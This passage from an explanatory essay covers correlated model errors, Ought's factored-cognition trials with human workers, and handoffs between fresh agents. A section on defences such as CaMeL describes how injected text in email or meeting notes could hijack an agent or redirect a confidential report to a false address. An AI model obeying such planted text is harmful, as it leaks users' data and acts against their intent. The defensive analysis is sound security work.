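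Li and Hai tried a related change, asking models to reason step by step before voting. Among eleven open-weight models, estimated correlations on bad items fell by between 0.13 and 0.36, depending on the task, though the drop in mathematics could have been chance. Among eight leading commercial models, they found no clear change. For repeated answers from one model on factual claims, the correlation fell from about 1 to 0.8. To allow for reasoning, they raised the limit on each reply from at most 64 tokens to between 1,024 and 2,048, so the extra independence could require a lot more computation. Discarding malformed replies, as MAKER does, removes some shared errors with much less computation, but it only works when a model's confusion affects the format of its reply.

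A checker also needs to avoid making the same errors as the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, finds that every model tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. But a different model isn't always a better checker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best review by a second model caught 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for review by the same model. On code, the second model caught slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. Only 36% of its objections were correct, compared with 47% for the same model, and someone has to spend time on the incorrect ones.

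Checks that bring in new evidence can help even when the same model carries them out. *VeriHarness* (2026) has the checker look up specific sources or redo specific calculations, both for claims the attempts dispute and for claims they all agree on. In Kota's test, one more query, a search for Glen Powell's name, might have corrected all three models, but nothing triggered that search because the vote was unanimous.

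## Experiments that limit what each worker or model sees

Meta-execution shows each copy only a fragment of the text, which is meant to prevent the errors that copies share when they all read the same thing, but a group working this way may be unable to do the task. From 2018 to 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether such groups could succeed, using people in place of the copies. It called the approach factored cognition: solving a hard problem by splitting it into parts that people can do without knowing the rest.

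### Ninety seconds or ten minutes per person

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one piece of a problem in a web application, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass subquestions to others.

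Ought (2018) reports that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly twelve times as long. If that is elapsed time, the total working time was even longer, because several people worked at once. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

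Distillation could confine this overhead to training, but human time is scarce during training too. At two hours each, 10,000 training answers would take 20,000 hours, compared with fewer than 1,700 hours if one person read each passage in ten minutes.

Ought tried to save time by adding "oracles", participants who knew the whole text and directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. It also built software that recorded how people answered questions and reused their steps. An engineer tested the software on the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computation. After he worked through two small expressions by hand, the software could evaluate every later expression without help. Reading comprehension lacks the fixed rules of the lambda calculus, so much less of the work would carry over between questions.

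The 90-second limit proved a poor way to make people divide up the work, because it made them rush. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This is also closer to Christiano's proposal, since a person in a hurry can still read a corrupting sentence.

In a separate trial in autumn 2018, described in Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, players passed programming problems from one person to the next. Each player had ten minutes with the problem, the code so far and a shared document of notes. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. About 100 people made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four.

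That is an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes, per problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But the attempts were unevenly spread, the players varied greatly in skill, and some might not have solved the problems alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Such a job didn't require understanding the original problem, but someone who did understand the problem had to define the job first.

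### Judging an expert's answer in pieces

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and asked them to judge experts' answers in pieces instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and there is little point in reproducing piece by piece what an expert can already do. Producing answers in pieces had also required extremely large trees of questions. A judgement of which answer is better can also serve as a reward for a model that can't exactly imitate a human demonstration.

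The new trials included a deliberate saboteur. For example, a judge had to decide which of two experts had correctly described a critic's opinion of an album. One expert was honest, while the other tried to win with a plausible wrong answer. Both could read the whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest in which another judge chose between the two experts' replies. The experts could say anything, but they couldn't misquote the review.

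These trees also grew too large. If every judge asked six questions and the questions went three levels deep, a single decision would need 259 judges. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts choose one branch to dispute and concede the rest, which would reduce the 259 judgements to four. Debate saves human judgements in much the same way.

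With only one branch, however, one careless judge can decide the result. Ought found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or chose the wrong answer by accident, so it began giving the same task to several people and letting them vote. Limiting what people saw therefore made redundancy necessary, as the calculation for narrow windows suggests. In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

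### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

Ought's next trial (2020) was simpler and produced the clearest figures. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a short argument for the claim. Larger arguments supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then assessed single steps, and a claim passed only if every step in its argument did.

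The table shows results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data.

| What the judges saw | Judgements per argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 17 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 7 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
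| Single steps of the larger argument | 32 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The larger arguments took more than four times as many judgements as plain quotes, and Ought's results don't show whether they were really more accurate. An informed person could have settled each claim by reading a review of about 5,000 characters.

The method accepted only 42% of true claims, about what one would expect when it rejects an argument if any step fails. The larger arguments averaged about four steps. If judges accept a valid step 80% of the time, all four steps pass only 41% of the time.

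Judges often disagreed about the same step, so the result depended on how Ought combined their judgements. The best setting for the larger arguments rejected a step if any judge's confidence in it fell below about 23%, which came close to giving every judge a veto. Using the median judgement and requiring at least 75% confidence reduced accuracy to 55%.

Limiting what each copy sees can create shared errors as well as prevent them. Some of the mistakes came from misleading pieces of text, and more judges would not have corrected them. For example, one false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, so no 200-character quote could convey it. Every judge of that step saw the same misleading fragment, so a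 vote among them could easily be wrong.

Other claims were true but hard to prove with short quotes. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotes would not show that it is. This is a small example of Wei Dai's objection that some kinds of understanding require the whole text. Ought hoped that larger arguments would help.

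Weaknesses in the trial may also have made the method look better than it is. Ought's employees wrote the claims and arguments, chose claims that suited short arguments, and knew what the experiment was for. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgements that participants said this had affected.

Ought ended these trials at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, which was at first a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes forecasting as a way to test delegating thought to machines, and still lists factored cognition among the unproven methods that might be needed to exceed human performance. Elicit later became a research assistant. In *AMA Ought*, a question-and-answer session, staff explained that the quality of forecasts depended more on research and reasoning than on forecasting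 software, and that building a product gave them faster feedback.

Elicit still divided questions into smaller ones, but now to make each step easy to check, with no particular effort to hide dangerous text from the model. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it might ask a model whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

The trials with people have not shown that a group of narrowly informed workers can reliably match one informed person, which meta-execution requires. They also don't show that factored cognition fails, because the trees were small, the participants had little practice, and Ought used dozens of judgements where a full amplification scheme would use thousands of calls.

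### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

Language models have made a more limited form of the same precaution practical. An agent that reads email or web pages may come across text that looks like an instruction from its user, and the model can't reliably tell it from a real one. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the agent between two models, one that reads the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, and another that reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software passes results between them, and the planning model sees only a label for each result, much as a copy in meta-execution sees a pointer.

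CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, adds stricter rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the report he requested at the last meeting. The system would work as follows:

1. The planning model writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, gets the name of the report and Bob's address from them, fetches the report and sends it.
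2. The software runs the program. When it reaches the notes, it asks the second model to extract the name and the address.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a security rule, such as one that allows a confidential report to go only to people who already have access to it.

The planning model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to the program. The dual-model pattern has this protection too, but the notes might still contain a false address for Bob. CaMeL's record of sources and its security rules are meant to stop the report from being sent to that address. These protections hold even if the second model is completely fooled, as long as the rules are right and the software has no bugs.

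Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and typically used a little under three times as many tokens. Some drop in completed tasks seems unavoidable, because a planner that can't read an email can't write a complete program for "do whatever this email asks".

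CaMeL's increase in token use exceeds Christiano's tentative limit of a doubling but is well below the tenfold slowdown he considered almost hopeless. Distillation can't remove the extra tokens without giving up the guarantee, because the protection comes from the software around the models. A single model trained to reproduce CaMeL's answers would have to read the untrusted text itself and could be misled by it.

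CaMeL and meta-execution both pass pointers instead of content. In meta-execution, each copy decides which pointers to open and how to divide its question, so the protection depends on good judgement at every step. In CaMeL, a program enforces fixed rules that a misled model can't relax. This makes the protection easier to verify, but only for harms the rules cover.

CaMeL also divides the work only once. If the user asks whether a lease allows dogs, the second model may read the whole lease, and misleading text in it could lead the model to answer wrongly. The software would stop that answer from triggering a forbidden action, but the user would still get bad advice. Meta-execution is meant to protect the answer as well. Iterated amplification needs this stronger protection because it mainly produces answers, and the next model learns from them.

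### When a fresh agent beats a long-running one

Limiting what a model sees can also prevent ordinary mistakes. Models often become less accurate as a conversation grows, so a developer may get better results by stopping an agent partway through a task and having a fresh one continue from a short note. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when the benefit of a fresh start outweighs the loss of the information the note omits.

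They measure each loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that the losses from successive steps add up. A loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failure. Their simplest case uses four quantities:

- *k* is the number of tokens that each step adds to the conversation.
- λ is the extra loss at a step for each token already in the conversation.
- *s* is the length of the note, in tokens.
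- *h* is the loss from each handoff, because the note leaves something out or gets it wrong.

Suppose a task has *L* steps and a new agent takes over after every one. Averaged over the steps after the first, a single long-running agent would carry *kL*/2 more tokens of old work than a fresh agent, which carries a note of *s* tokens instead. The fresh agents therefore do better if λ*kL*/2 is greater than λ*s* + *h*, or

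*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

In Anchan and Sen's example, each step adds 400 tokens, a note has 300, λ is five in a million and *h* is 0.02. The right side is then 21.5, so fresh agents do better from 22 steps onward. If accuracy doesn't fall as the conversation grows, λ is zero and a single agent is always at least as good.

Handing over after every step is usually wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about

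√(2*h* / (λ*k*))

which is 4.5 in the example. If each handoff lost four times as much, each agent should do twice as many steps.

Anchan and Sen tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, which had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one and gave only its identifying code, so the agent needed to know amounts from up to twelve steps before. One system used a single agent throughout. The other started a new agent after every five transactions, with a note containing the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions. Each system worked through the same 100 lists at each length:

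| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, fresh agents | Tokens written, one agent | Tokens written, fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The long-running agent made steadily more mistakes as its conversation grew, from 2.7% of transactions below 2,000 tokens to about 71% above 36,000. Anchan and Sen's model predicted that fresh agents would start to outperform it at about 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest lists had 20 transactions, so the experiment supports the prediction for long tasks but doesn't test where the advantage begins.

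For lists of 100 transactions, fresh agents also processed only about 200,000 input tokens per list, compared with 2 million for the single agent, which reread the whole conversation at every step. Fresh agents would save less computation if the developer could store and reuse text the model had already processed. On a long task that divides neatly, narrow contexts can both improve accuracy and reduce computation.

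Anchan and Sen measured the losses from the notes separately. After twelve transactions, the model did the next five twice, once by continuing the conversation and once from a note. Starting from a note actually led to fewer mistakes, because the conversation was shorter. After adjusting for that advantage, they estimated how much the missing information reduced the chance of getting all five right:

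| Average length of note | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| 137 tokens | 7.4% |
| 183 tokens | 3.5% |
| 255 tokens | 1.5% |

Longer notes seem to lose less, but the estimates are very uncertain. For the 183-token notes, which followed the same instructions as those in the main experiment, plausible values range from a 16% reduction to a 10% improvement. One of those 100 notes failed to carry the balance forward correctly. If that rate is typical, a list of 100 transactions, which involves 19 handoffs, has a 17% chance of at least one such failure.

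A wrong balance also causes later errors. Some transactions charged a percentage of the current balance, and in the second half of long lists the fresh agents got 283 out of 340 of these wrong when they started from a wrong balance, compared with 3 out of 55 when they started from a correct one. Similarly, the bug in Ought's 41-player relay persisted because each newcomer had too little context to find it. MAKER's handoffs lose no necessary information, because the next copy needs only the puzzle's position, but a wrong position would also cause later errors.

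The notes worked as well as they did partly because Anchan and Sen knew what a later agent would need. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, and every note listed the last twelve. In an investigation or a negotiation, an agent may not know which detail will matter later, and Christiano's consensus state has the same problem.

These handoffs also offer little security. The agent that writes a note has read its whole share of the input, so if it is corrupted, it can pass a false balance or a bad argument to every agent after it. Meta-execution would need to divide the writing of the note too, which would add calls and more chances to lose information.

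Starting afresh also isn't always the most efficient remedy for a long context. In another test, Anchan and Sen placed up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but with the longest text it left out the required answer line in 51 replies (25.5%). It had still worked out the right number in 47 of them. They expect that repeating the instruction next to the question, which would take a few extra tokens and no handoff, would prevent many of these omissions.
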